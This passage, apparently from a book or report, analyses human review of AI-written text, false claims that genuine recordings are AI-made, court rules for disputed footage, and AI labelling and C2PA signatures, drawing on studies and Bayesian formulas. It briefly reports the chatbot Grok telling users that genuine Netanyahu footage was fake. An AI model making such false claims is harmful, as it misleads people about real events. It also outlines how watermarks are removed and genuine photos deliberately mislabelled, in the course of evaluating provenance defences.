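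A company could pay its programmers a bonus for each serious fault they find in AI-written code. Unless false alarms were penalized, the bonus would also encourage them to object to everything. The bonus might still suit code better than prose, because a programmer can often prove that a fault is real by writing a test that fails.

### Second chances and second readers

In *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search*, Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips combined a second reader with the correction key that Fleck and Mitroff had used. In each of two experiments, 24 people searched 1,000 mammograms once alone and once in pairs. The researchers had pasted a cancer into 20 of the mammograms. Pairs in the same room had to agree on an answer. For pairs in separate rooms, a cancer counted as found if either person reported it.

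| | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, one reader | 15.7% | 7.5% |
| First experiment, two readers in one room | 15.8% | 2.5% |
| Second experiment, one reader | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Second experiment, two readers in separate rooms | 2.9% | 0% |

Letting single readers correct their answers cut their misses roughly in half. Adding a second reader eliminated most of the remaining misses, and false alarms did not rise significantly. Kunar and colleagues found that pairs in the same room became more sensitive, while pairs in separate rooms had a lower joint criterion for reporting a target, as expected when a report from either person is enough.

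The pairs' miss rate of zero is not very surprising. If two readers each miss 6.5% of cancers independently, both will miss the same one 0.4% of the time, or about one of the 240 cancers that the 12 pairs saw. The misses were plausibly independent because anyone who looked at the cancers could easily recognise them. Wolfe (2024) found that most errors in searches for a T among Ls were also random, so a second look could catch them.

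Radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. In the clinical data of *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, having two radiologists read each mammogram and discuss disagreements raised the share of cancers detected from 63.9% to 68.6%. If their misses had been independent and either could refer a patient, they would have detected 87%. Some of the missed cancers were probably invisible at the time, so no number of readers would have found them.

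*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows that a second radiologist caught more cancers but raised more false alarms for each one. Among 99,013 mammograms, the first radiologist found 616 cancers and recalled 2,312 healthy women, which is fewer than four false alarms per cancer. A second radiologist, who did not know the first one's verdict, found 82 more cancers and recalled 530 more healthy women, which is between six and seven false alarms per extra cancer.

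For AI output, the second reader could be another person or another model. Either should work best if it doesn't see the first verdict and can stop a faulty item alone, since a majority vote can let more errors through when all the reviewers are reluctant to object. A model from a different developer may miss different errors from the model that wrote the text. But a person who knows that a model is also checking may check less carefully (automation complacency), which would offset some of the benefit.

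An undo option takes much less work. If an email program held each approved letter for a minute before sending it, a doctor who clicked "approve" out of habit would have time to take it back, but the delay wouldn't help a doctor who read the wrong dose and believed it.

### Sorting by risk

Unlike planting errors, which makes errors seem more common than they are, sorting items by risk raises the actual error rate among the items people review. If a program scores each item by how likely it is to be faulty and sends reviewers only the highest-scoring ones, they have good reason to lower their threshold for flagging an error.

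Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 letters are faulty. In the 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 30% of targets when prevalence was 1% and 16% when it was 10%. The table applies those rates to a reviewer who reads every letter and to one who reads only the letters a sorting program passes on.

| | No sorting | Program finds 80 of the 100 | Program finds 95 of the 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
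| Letters reviewed | 10,000 | 800 | 950 |
| Base rate of errors in that pile | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 30 | 13 | 15 |
| Errors in the pile nobody reads | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Errors let through | 30 | 33 | 20 |

If the program finds 80 of the 100 faulty letters, slightly more errors get through than with a full review, but the reviewer reads less than a tenth as many letters. Sorting catches as many errors as a full review when the program finds about 83 of the faulty letters, because the reviewer catches 84% of those, or about 70. The reviewer could also spend some of the time saved reading the risky letters more carefully.

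Sorting can also reduce false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly objects to 1% of correct letters raises 99 false alarms in a full review. A reviewer who checks only the pile of 800 raises 36, even when wrongly objecting to 5% of correct letters.

This calculation's weak point is its assumption that reviewers miss fewer errors once the pile is sorted. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers when half the cases had cancer than they did in the clinic, but their cases weren't sorted by risk. In Yan's experiment, a model filtered out routine requests, but people were no better at refusing the bad ones. If the reviewer still missed 30% of errors after sorting, 44 errors would get through with the program that finds 80 faulty letters.

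Errors in the unread pile reach the letters' readers unless someone later notices them. In the first sorted example, that pile holds 20 faulty letters among 9,200, or about 0.2%. These are the errors that the program failed to recognise. If the program is a model similar to the one that wrote the letters, it may miss an error for the same reason that the other model made it. Leaving the pile unread does more harm if the program misses something any doctor would notice, such as a letter about the wrong patient, than if the errors are so subtle that a person would have missed them too.

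An organisation can check the unread pile by sampling it, but this is slow when errors are rare. A random sample of 500 of the 9,200 letters has about a one in three chance of containing none of the 20 faulty ones. Errors are also rarer in the unread pile than in the original stream, so a reviewer is likely to miss more than 30% of those in the sample.

Planted errors may be most useful in that sample, where they would keep the reader alert and show what share of errors the reader catches. If the reader finds 14 of 20 planted errors and 2 real ones, the sample probably contained about 3 real errors (2 divided by 0.7), or roughly 55 in the whole unread pile. With so few errors, the estimate is very rough, and it will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones.

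## False claims that a genuine recording is AI-made

A politician caught on camera saying something offensive can claim that the video is a deepfake. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron predicted that such claims would become more believable as people learned how convincing fakes can be. They called the benefit to the person making the claim the "liar's dividend". They argued that teaching the public about deepfakes increases this dividend because it gives people a reason to doubt genuine recordings too. The warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested did make people doubt genuine recordings.

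Chesney and Citron also expected motivated reasoning to play a part. People readily accept information that suits them, and the existence of deepfakes gives a politician's supporters an excuse to ignore a damaging video. If an excuse is all they need, a denial should persuade mainly supporters, and the share of videos that are fake should hardly matter once people know that fakes exist. Denials should become more persuasive to everybody as fakes spread if viewers instead reason from how common fakes are.

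### The dividend as an inference

Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, turn the argument about how common fakes are into a formula. A viewer sees a political recording that has passed a detector. As before, *p* is the base rate, here the share of political recordings in circulation that are fake, and *H* and *F* are the detector's hit and false-alarm rates. Let *s* be the share of genuine recordings that carry a digital signature. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an unsigned recording is genuine if it has passed the detector:

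credibility = (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *F*) / [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)(1 − *F*) + *p*(1 − *H*)].

The liar's dividend is 1 minus this figure. The table shows credibility when nobody signs recordings (*s* = 0), for two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of genuine recordings. The book discusses shares of 10% and 30%, and the lower rows apply its formula to higher shares.

| Share of recordings that are fake | Detector catches 70% of fakes | Detector catches 90% of fakes |
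|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97% | 99% |
| 30% | 88% | 96% |
| 50% | 76% | 90% |
| 80% | 44% | 70% |

With the weaker detector, the dividend grows from 3% to 12% as fakes go from 10% to 30% of recordings, but a recording that passes is still very probably genuine. Fakes would have to make up 76% of all recordings before one that passed was more likely to be fake than genuine. At any share below that, a voter who accepts the likelier explanation should reject the denial. A 12% chance that the recording is fake matters more to a juror who has to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, or to an editor afraid of publishing a fake.

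The formula covers only recordings that pass the detector. If the detector wrongly flags a genuine recording, the person in it can deny it much more credibly, because when 30% of recordings are fake, 86% of those the weaker detector flags are fake. Viewers who rely on their own eyes mistake genuine recordings for fakes more often. In the deepfake experiment by Josephs and colleagues, participants who saw equal numbers of real and fake clips called 28% of the real ones fake. At the participants' hit and false-alarm rates, if 30% of recordings are fake, a recording that viewers find suspicious is about as likely to be genuine as fake.

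### Which fakes should count

The formula's base rate is the share of fakes among all political recordings, but a viewer has to judge one recording of one person. Fakes of that person in that kind of situation may be much more or less common than fakes in general. Suppose 10% of all political recordings are fake, but fakes make up half of the clips in which a famous leader seems to confess to a crime and 1% of the clips of a county official at a routine meeting. With the weaker detector, a clip of the leader's confession is 76% credible and a clip of the official is 99.7% credible.

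Nobody publishes figures on what share of videos of a particular kind of person are AI-made, and this helps people who falsely deny a genuine recording. A county official can cite reports that the internet is full of AI videos, although almost none of them show county officials. A leader who denies a recorded confession is more believable because AI videos of leaders are more common, but the denial would be just as believable if the confession were real.

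The formula also omits the evidence from the denial itself. Victims of fakes nearly always deny them. If guilty people always deny genuine recordings too, a denial is not evidence either way. If only half of them do, a denial doubles the odds that the recording is fake, which raises a 12% chance to 21%. If nine in ten do, the chance rises only to 13%. False denials should therefore become less effective as more people make them, provided that viewers notice how often denials turn out to be false. An apology is almost conclusive evidence that the recording is genuine, because few people apologise for something they did not do.

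Finally, the formula uses the true base rate of fakes, but viewers go by how common they think fakes are. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, concludes that AI-generated disinformation is still limited in Sudan, yet people there often dismiss genuine footage as AI-made. Darapaneni and colleagues also concede that voters may not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that a denial would then mainly give people permission to disbelieve what they already wanted to disbelieve, which is close to Chesney and Citron's point about motivated reasoning.

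### Denials in experiments

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports the first experiments on whether false denials work. Its five studies surveyed 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive remark. In three studies all participants read about the remark, and in the other two some read about it while others watched a short video of it.

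In four of the studies, the politician then either stayed silent or gave a response, written by the researchers, that falsely claimed misinformation. The politician said the story was false if it was presented as text, or a deepfake if it was presented as video. One version of the claim stressed how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

When the evidence against the politician was text, both versions of the claim raised support for the politician. In the first study, 44% of participants said they would not support a politician who stayed silent, compared with 32% to 34% when the politician claimed misinformation. When the evidence was video, three of the four comparisons showed no clear benefit. The exception was the November 2022 study's test of the claim that blamed opponents.

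In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel thought it was too early to conclude that false denials don't work against video. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in a German online study a genuine clip of an American state politician, either Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, speaking with slurred words and long pauses. Participants imagined finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. They then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake.

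Participants who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability at 4.2 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those who read the apology. They were also more inclined to think someone had manipulated the video. On a scale where 4 meant "undecided" and 7 meant "manipulated", the claim raised the average from 4.1 to 5.2 for Phelan and from 3.3 to 4.1 for Comey.

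The table sets the results side by side. Effects are in standard deviations, and Grohmann's is calculated from the published test statistics.

| Study | Form of the evidence | What the politician did otherwise | Benefit of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues, four studies | Text | Stayed silent | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Schiff and colleagues, two studies | Video | Stayed silent | No clear benefit in three comparisons, 0.14 in the fourth |
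| Schiff and colleagues, one study | Text | Apologised | 0.10 |
| Grohmann and colleagues | Video | Apologised | About 1 |

The two teams did not make the same comparison for video, so their results do not contradict each other. A politician who apologises for being drunk confirms both that the video is genuine and that the accusation is true. The gap between the apology group and the deepfake-claim group could therefore arise because the apology lowered people's opinion of the politician, because the deepfake claim raised it, or both. Grohmann and colleagues chose the apology because it used to be the customary response to video evidence, but they acknowledge that it would be useful to add a group whose politician stayed silent.

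The study's own analysis suggests that the apology caused much of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. Doubts about the video accounted for only about 0.20 points. Many participants may have thought less of a politician who admitted to being drunk at work.

The apology cannot fully explain the gap, because Schiff's team also compared a false claim with an apology and found an effect only a tenth as large. That study used text, and denials otherwise worked better against text than against video. Part of the gap probably comes from the type of scandal and the questions asked. Drunkenness at work bears directly on whether someone is a capable leader, whereas Schiff's participants said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to a politician who had made an offensive remark.

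Familiarity may also matter. According to Grohmann and colleagues, half of the videos in the American studies were somewhat familiar to participants, and people tend to believe information more when they have encountered it before. The Germans were judging strangers who spoke a foreign language, so they had less basis for deciding whether the speech sounded natural. Viewers might also expect slurring and odd pauses in a clumsy fake. Even after Phelan had apologised, participants were on average undecided about whether the video was manipulated.

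The German sample was small, and 63% of the participants were students. They could not vote for either politician and had no loyalty to either one's party. By 2024, deepfakes were also more realistic and had received more publicity than when Schiff's team collected its data. Because the studies differ in all these ways, it is unclear how much each difference affected the results.

Neither team varied how common fakes were, or how common participants believed them to be, so their results show that a false claim can help the person who makes it, but not that it helps more as fakes spread. Schiff and colleagues came closest to testing this when they repeated their first study 21 months later. Between the two studies, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%, and the claim that blamed opponents began to work against video. In an article for Brookings, the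 researchers suggested that false deepfake claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

The details don't fit that explanation very well. Awareness of deepfakes should most strengthen the claim that it is hard to know what is true, but that claim still had no clear effect against video in the later study. That study also took place just after the 2022 American elections, when partisan feeling may have been stronger, and recruited participants from a different platform.

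Some of the liar's dividend may come from denial itself, which predates AI. In the study that included an apology, politicians who claimed the story was misinformation gained only 0.06 standard deviations more support than those who simply denied it, a difference that could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues point out that plain denials may work better now that people expect misinformation, but they had no earlier data for comparison.

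### Denials and doubts in public

False claims that a genuine recording is AI-made can come from the person in it or start among viewers. The most prominent recent case started among viewers in March 2026, during the war with Iran, when rumours spread that the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, was dead. After he gave a video press conference on 12 March, social media users shared a still in which his hand seemed to have six fingers. They concluded that the video was AI-generated and that he must have died.

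*A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how Netanyahu tried to disprove the rumour. On 15 March he posted a video of himself in a café, holding up both hands, and on the following two days he posted more videos of himself with other people. Some viewers doubted the café video because his coffee did not spill, and the next one because his ring seemed to disappear. The phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between 9 and 17 March. Posts mocking the rumour could contain the same phrase, so the count measures attention to the rumour rather than belief in it.

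There is strong evidence that the café video is genuine. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and its interior matched footage from 2025. A detection company that Hany Farid co-founded found no signs of AI. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026) reports that three more teams of experts examined the video for the human rights organisation WITNESS and judged it very likely authentic. Two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed the videos, but they established that a screen in the café showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as sceptics claimed.

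Fakes of Netanyahu were circulating, including an apparent AI video from 11 March that showed a man who resembled him lying on rubble. A viewer who had seen it had some reason to be careful with the next clip, as the formula implies. But many doubters did not seem to weigh the evidence. Tal Hagin, an analyst whom Chowdhury interviewed, noticed that when someone disproved one supposed sign of AI, doubters moved on to another without reconsidering the first. Grok, the chatbot built into X, also told users that the footage was fake, and community notes repeated the claim.

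When many people examine every frame of a video, they will nearly always find something odd, even if they don't strongly expect it to be fake. Suppose a genuine video has 20 details that people might check, and each has a 5% chance of looking wrong because of compression or an awkward angle. If these chances are independent, 64% of such videos will have at least one suspicious detail. Sceptics had more details to check each time Netanyahu posted a new video.

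Other viewers' doubts are easier to settle. In September 2026, a community note claimed that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising two Californian politicians was fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the video to the summer of 2025, found that news outlets had covered his remarks, and ran it through six detection tools, which all rated it real. Few viewers would go to that trouble. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), the researcher Alberto Fittarelli said of the Netanyahu videos that checking everything is exhausting and not everyone has the resources to do it.

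Officials can also cast doubt on footage without calling any particular recording fake. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article that cites the news agency AFP, reports that President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of unrest after riots in France in October 2026. He did not say which images he meant, so nobody can check the accusation, and viewers may apply it to genuine footage as well. Some of the images may well have been fake, so this is not an established case of the liar's dividend.

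In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a joint statement that a leaked recording of him and two other men was AI-generated. He argued that anyone could now imitate a voice from public samples. Investigations found the recording authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on Ardol's post and found that 91% expressed distrust of the post and 2% expressed belief in it.

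About a third of the reasons commenters gave concerned the recording itself. These commenters thought AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it becomes weaker as voice cloning improves. Other commenters cited Ardol's reputation.

Mohamed made the same analysis of 106 comments on a March 2024 post that presented a deepfake, a cloned voice of Sudan's army chief, as genuine. Of these comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust. Only about a tenth of the reasons for distrust mentioned AI, while more than a third concerned the person who posted it. Some commenters accepted the fake audio as real and defended what the general seemed to say. Sudanese commenters thus rejected both a false recording and a false denial, mostly without judging how well either recording was made.

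These figures describe popular comments by people who chose to reply, so they don't measure Sudanese opinion. Mohamed coded the comments by hand, and the "distrust" label covered doubts about the whole post as well as the recording. Still, the case shows that a denial can fail badly when the audience already thinks the speaker is dishonest.

### Partisanship and trust in the speaker

Partisanship seems to increase the liar's dividend without being necessary for it. In Schiff's studies, when politicians blamed their opponents for a text report, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations among members of their own party and by 0.17 among members of the other party. The German participants in Grohmann's study had no obvious stake in either politician, but the deepfake claim still changed their answers.

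Higher support does not always mean that people believe the denial. In their first, second and fourth studies, Schiff and colleagues found no clear effect of the denial on whether participants believed the story. In the fifth, they asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Belief fell from 44% when the politician stayed silent to about 35% when the politician claimed misinformation. The earlier question may have been too vague, since "the story" could also have meant the politician's denial. Alternatively, some people may know the politician is lying and admire the willingness to fight back.

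Trust in the speaker is easier to include in the inference, as a belief about how likely that person is to deny a genuine recording. A viewer who thinks the politician usually tells the truth should take a denial seriously, but one who thinks he always lies learns nothing from it. By this reasoning, Ardol's denial failed because commenters expected him to lie, and it would have failed even if fakes had been common. Distrust can also make people doubt genuine recordings. People who believed the Israeli government was hiding Netanyahu's death had no reason to accept a video just because it came from his official account.

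An experiment could separate these explanations by telling randomly chosen groups that 5%, 20% or 50% of political videos online are fake. Everyone would then see the same genuine video, followed by no response, a plain denial, a claim that the video is a deepfake, or an apology. If people reason from the base rate, the advantage of claiming a deepfake over staying silent should grow with the stated percentage, among both opponents and supporters. If they want an excuse, that advantage should grow little, and mostly among supporters. People adjust sluggishly in other judgment tasks, which suggests that even a real effect of the base rate might be small.

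A fact-check can reduce the benefit of falsely calling a genuine recording fake. In one of Schiff's studies, a politician's claim of misinformation raised their support by 0.08 standard deviations, but the gain disappeared when participants also read a fact-check rejecting the claim. The gain was only borderline statistically significant. Outside a study, a fact-check usually arrives later than the denial and reaches fewer people.

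### Disputed recordings in court

Courts heard similar defences before deepfakes existed. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) compares the deepfake claim to the "Trojan horse" defence, in which defendants blame malicious software or another person for illegal files on their computers. A deepfake claim may create reasonable doubt or leave the other side to prove that a recording is authentic.

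*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026) examines how the International Criminal Court should respond to false claims that genuine recordings are AI-made. The court already relies on online video. Its 2017 arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli, for example, drew on footage from social media. A defendant can easily claim that such footage is AI-made, but checking it may require the original file, platform records and a forensic expert.

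Dashti proposes three steps. First, the party offering the recording shows where it came from and how it reached the court. The objecting party must then give a reason specific to that recording, and "this could be fake" would not be enough. If the reason is good enough, the judges order further checks in proportion to the doubt and the recording's importance.

Bayes' rule supports requiring a specific reason to doubt a recording. The base rate already includes the general possibility of AI fakery, so repeating it adds no evidence about the disputed recording. A shadow that points the wrong way is evidence of fakery because it is more likely in a fake than in a genuine video. Missing metadata (the details of time, place and device stored with a file) is much weaker evidence because messaging apps often remove metadata from genuine videos too.

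One objection is that the rule makes defendants prove their innocence, when the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, forbids reversing the burden of proof. Dashti replies that the defendant would only have to explain why a recording needs a closer look, not prove that it is fake, and that the prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. This reply is persuasive if the threshold for the explanation is low. Dashti recognises that the rule should not demand too much, because a poorly funded defence team may have no access to the original file and so no way to discover what is wrong with it.

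American rulemakers have considered a two-step test for claims that a recording is AI-made. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering a recording needs enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party says it is. A draft addition, Rule 901(c), would require anyone who alleges AI fabrication to present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the recording would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. In 2025 the federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence rules kept this draft in reserve instead of publishing it for comment. The committee did propose a separate Rule 707, which covers the reliability of machine-generated analysis offered without an expert witness, not deepfakes.

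The draft sets a higher bar for the objector than Dashti does, since a specific reason for suspicion may not amount to evidence that could support a finding of fabrication. The higher bar would block more baseless objections, but also more justified ones from people who cannot afford an expert.

Technical checks will not settle every dispute. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can show that nobody has changed the file since investigators collected it, but not that it was genuine when someone first uploaded it. Dashti would therefore let judges consider a detector's result alongside other evidence, but not treat it as decisive. The lack of a digital signature should not count decisively against footage from a war zone either, because witnesses there use whatever phone they have.

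Independent evidence of the event can help more. Scottish law requires evidence from a second independent source for the crucial facts in a criminal case. If a recording has an 88% chance of being genuine, as it would with the weaker detector when three in ten recordings are fake, a witness could raise that to almost 99% by giving an account that is ten times more likely if the recording is genuine than if it is fake. A second copy of the same video would add nothing, and a witness who had only watched it online would add very little.

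## What labels and signatures do to unlabelled content

Courts and viewers would have fewer disputes if every recording carried a reliable mark of its origin. AI companies, platforms and camera makers are adding such marks to only some items, which affects how likely the unmarked ones are to be genuine. An unlabelled image is more likely to be genuine when platforms label many AI images, though widespread signing by cameras makes an unsigned photograph more likely to be AI-made.

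### How the marks work and fail

A visible label is a notice on a post, such as "AI info". The uploader can add it, or the platform can add it automatically after finding a hidden signal in the file. Labels are easy to overlook. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that Instagram and YouTube put some of theirs only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

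An AI tool adds a hidden watermark within the content by making tiny changes to the pixels or sound. A matching decoder can find these changes later, often even after someone has altered the file. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that an attacker with access to a public decoder can keep altering an image and checking it until the decoder no longer finds the watermark. Watermarks in text are weaker still, because paraphrasing can remove them.

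A signed record describes how a file was made and edited. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials. The camera or program attaches the record to the file and signs it with a secret key. If someone later changes the content or the record, the signature no longer matches. A valid signature shows who vouches for the file but doesn't prove that the content is true.

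Signed records are easy to lose, since a screenshot doesn't copy them and many platforms remove them. People who want to deceive can also choose an AI tool that adds no marks. Genuine photographs can get the wrong mark if someone edits them. Meta labelled some pictures "Made with AI", then changed the wording to "AI Info" after users complained that it was wrongly flagging their images, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026). Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attack" for causing this kind of mislabelling deliberately, which someone could do by making a trivial AI edit to a genuine photograph of a crime so that platforms label it as AI.

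A signature is also only as trustworthy as the device that made it. Someone who extracts a camera's secret key can sign a fake, and a signing camera pointed at a printed AI image will produce a validly signed photograph. Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline cameras cannot provide high-confidence records without protected hardware for the key. They are more optimistic about combining a securely signed record with a watermark that can recover it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues are less optimistic. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), they analysed C2PA's core protocols with formal methods and found that the current specifications do not achieve their security goals. They advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, so the independent analysis should carry more weight with a court.

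### How much AI content gets a label

Two teams uploaded AI images and videos to platforms in 2026 and checked which ones the platforms labelled. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Rijsbosch's team made 17 files with ten tools and uploaded them in September.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test | Labelled in Rijsbosch's test |
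|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% of images | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Instagram probably improved between the tests, because in September it labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI. But five files is a very small sample, and Indicator found that the result also depended on which device uploaded the file. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads in Rijsbosch's test (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a detectable signal. When the team downloaded its posts, most of the original signals had gone. Those that remained were the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could read.

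Labels cover a smaller share of the posts that matter most. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 400 posts found with search words such as "war" and "flood", and judged 43 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of these had a platform label. The true share could be higher or lower, because the researchers counted only fakes they could recognise. Five posts in their wider sample had an AI label even though the researchers could not tell they were AI-made.

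### The base rate among unmarked items

Suppose a share *p* of all items is machine-made and platforms label a fraction *L* of those. If they never label a genuine item, then

machine-made share of unlabelled items = *p*(1 − *L*) / (1 − *pL*).

With half of all items machine-made and 60% of those labelled, the machine-made share of unlabelled items falls from 50% to 29%.

Now suppose that nobody labels AI items, but a fraction *S* of genuine items carries a signature. Then

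machine-made share of unsigned items = *p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *S*)].

If 30% of all items are machine-made, signing 80% of the genuine ones raises the machine-made share of unsigned items from 30% to 68%. Darapaneni and colleagues' formula for the credibility of unsigned recordings includes this effect.

The two effects are easier to combine as odds. A missing label multiplies the odds that an item is machine-made by 1 − *L*, and a missing signature divides them by 1 − *S*. If the labelled fraction of machine-made items equals the signed fraction of genuine ones, the effects cancel. The table gives the machine-made share of items with neither mark when half of all items are machine-made.

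| Genuine items signed | No AI items labelled | A third labelled | 60% labelled | 90% labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% | 29% | 9% |
| Half | 67% | 57% | 44% | 17% |
| 80% | 83% | 77% | 67% | 33% |

These figures assume that labels are equally common on every kind of AI item. In practice, someone who fakes a missile strike has more reason to avoid a label than someone who makes a cartoon cat. For a viewer of war footage, the relevant figure is therefore the share of AI-made war footage that is labelled. Removing the 14 labelled deepfakes from Rijsbosch's sample lowers the share of deepfakes only from 11% to 7.5%, so the lack of a label on such a post is weak evidence that it is genuine.

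### Who gains and who pays

In the labelling example, a judge with a *d′* of 1.3 who sets the criterion to get the most answers right should become readier to accept unlabelled items. The judge then calls 9% of genuine items machine-made instead of 26%, which is good for honest photographers. But the judge also misses 52% of the unlabelled machine-made items instead of 26%, so labelling also helps anyone who gets a fake past the labelling system.

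In the signing example, the judge catches 89% of machine-made items, up from 50% before signing began. But signing harms people whose genuine items are unsigned. The judge calls 47% of those items machine-made, compared with 10% before. Out of 1,000 items, 700 are genuine. The judge wrongly doubts about 67 of these before signing and 66 afterwards, but those 66 are all among the 140 genuine items without a signature.

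Some unlabelled items will come from witnesses with old phones, people whose messaging app removed the C2PA record, or people who need to stay anonymous. The record can include the author and the editing history, so someone who films police violence may have good reason to delete it. Even a record without a name might help an investigator link several videos to one device. These people may have the most important footage and the fewest other ways to prove that it is genuine.

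Young and colleagues recognise that people may discredit authentic media because it lacks provenance, and call for research on how to display provenance. They also suggest that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results. This would prevent some false reassurance, but a genuine photograph with a weak record would then look the same as one with no record.

### Whether people draw the inference

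In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested how people respond to news headlines without a fact-checker's warning when other headlines have one. They argued that readers who see warnings on some false headlines will take the lack of a warning as a sign that a headline is true. This is rational to some extent, because fact-checkers might have checked the headline and found nothing wrong.

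In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false, on a scale from 0 to 1. For some participants, half of the false headlines carried a small notice saying that fact-checkers disputed them. A control group that saw no notices gave false headlines an average rating of 0.220. Participants who saw notices gave an average of 0.187 to false headlines with a notice and 0.229 to those without one, so the implied truth effect was real but very small, at 0.009. Many participants may not have noticed or understood the warning.

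The second experiment put a red "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines and asked 1,568 people what they would consider sharing. They would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped headlines and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones, compared with 29.8% of false headlines in the control group. Because most false headlines had a stamp, the stamps still cut the overall rate for false headlines to about 21%.

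A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on three quarters of the true headlines. The implied truth effect reversed slightly, with the odds of sharing an unstamped headline about a fifth lower than in the control group. Because equal shares of true and false headlines were stamped, the effects of a missing "TRUE" stamp and a missing "FALSE" stamp should have cancelled out, so people reacted a little too strongly to the missing "TRUE" stamp. They may also have shared fewer unstamped headlines because verified ones were available. Either way, true headlines that nobody had checked were at a disadvantage, as genuine unsigned photographs would be if signing became common.

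Experiments with AI labels have found similar effects. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of them with AI images, and asked whether the event in each picture had happened. Some participants saw a label on three of the six AI images. Both the "AI-generated" and "Misleading" labels lowered belief in those images by about 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.057 standard deviations.

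That rise was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The labels raised the genuine share of unlabelled images from 50% to 67%, so a viewer who could not otherwise tell the images apart should have become 17 points more confident that they were genuine. Participants didn't know these shares, and someone who could partly recognise AI images should have moved less, but the response still seems far too small. Belief rose somewhat more for genuine photographs than for unlabelled AI images, so the labels may have slightly widened the gap in belief between the two, though this difference could be chance.

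*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people between them, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled content seem more authentic. *It Works When It Works* found almost no net effect on unlabelled AI images, which it explains by two effects cancelling out. Labels made later unlabelled images seem more likely to be human-made, but they also made people more sceptical in general. In terms of the formula, a label gives people reason to think both that the platform catches AI images (a higher *L*) and that there are many of them (a higher *p*). The added scepticism resembles the doubt that Wolf's participants felt about human-made videos after watching disclosed AI ones.

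### Labels and the truth of a claim

AI labels help people recognise which images are AI-made, but there is little evidence that they help people tell true claims from false ones. The study by Höltervennhoff's team is the most informative because it measured sensitivity separately from bias. In April 2025, 1,354 people from the United States and the EU judged the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the claims were true and half were false, and each kind was split evenly between posts with AI images and posts with human-made ones. A control group saw no labels.

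In this analysis, *d′* measures how well people told true claims from false ones. It was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely significant difference (*p* = 0.046). The criterion averaged +0.47, meaning people were reluctant to call claims true, and it did not differ reliably between the groups. Labels therefore neither improved discernment nor made people more sceptical overall.

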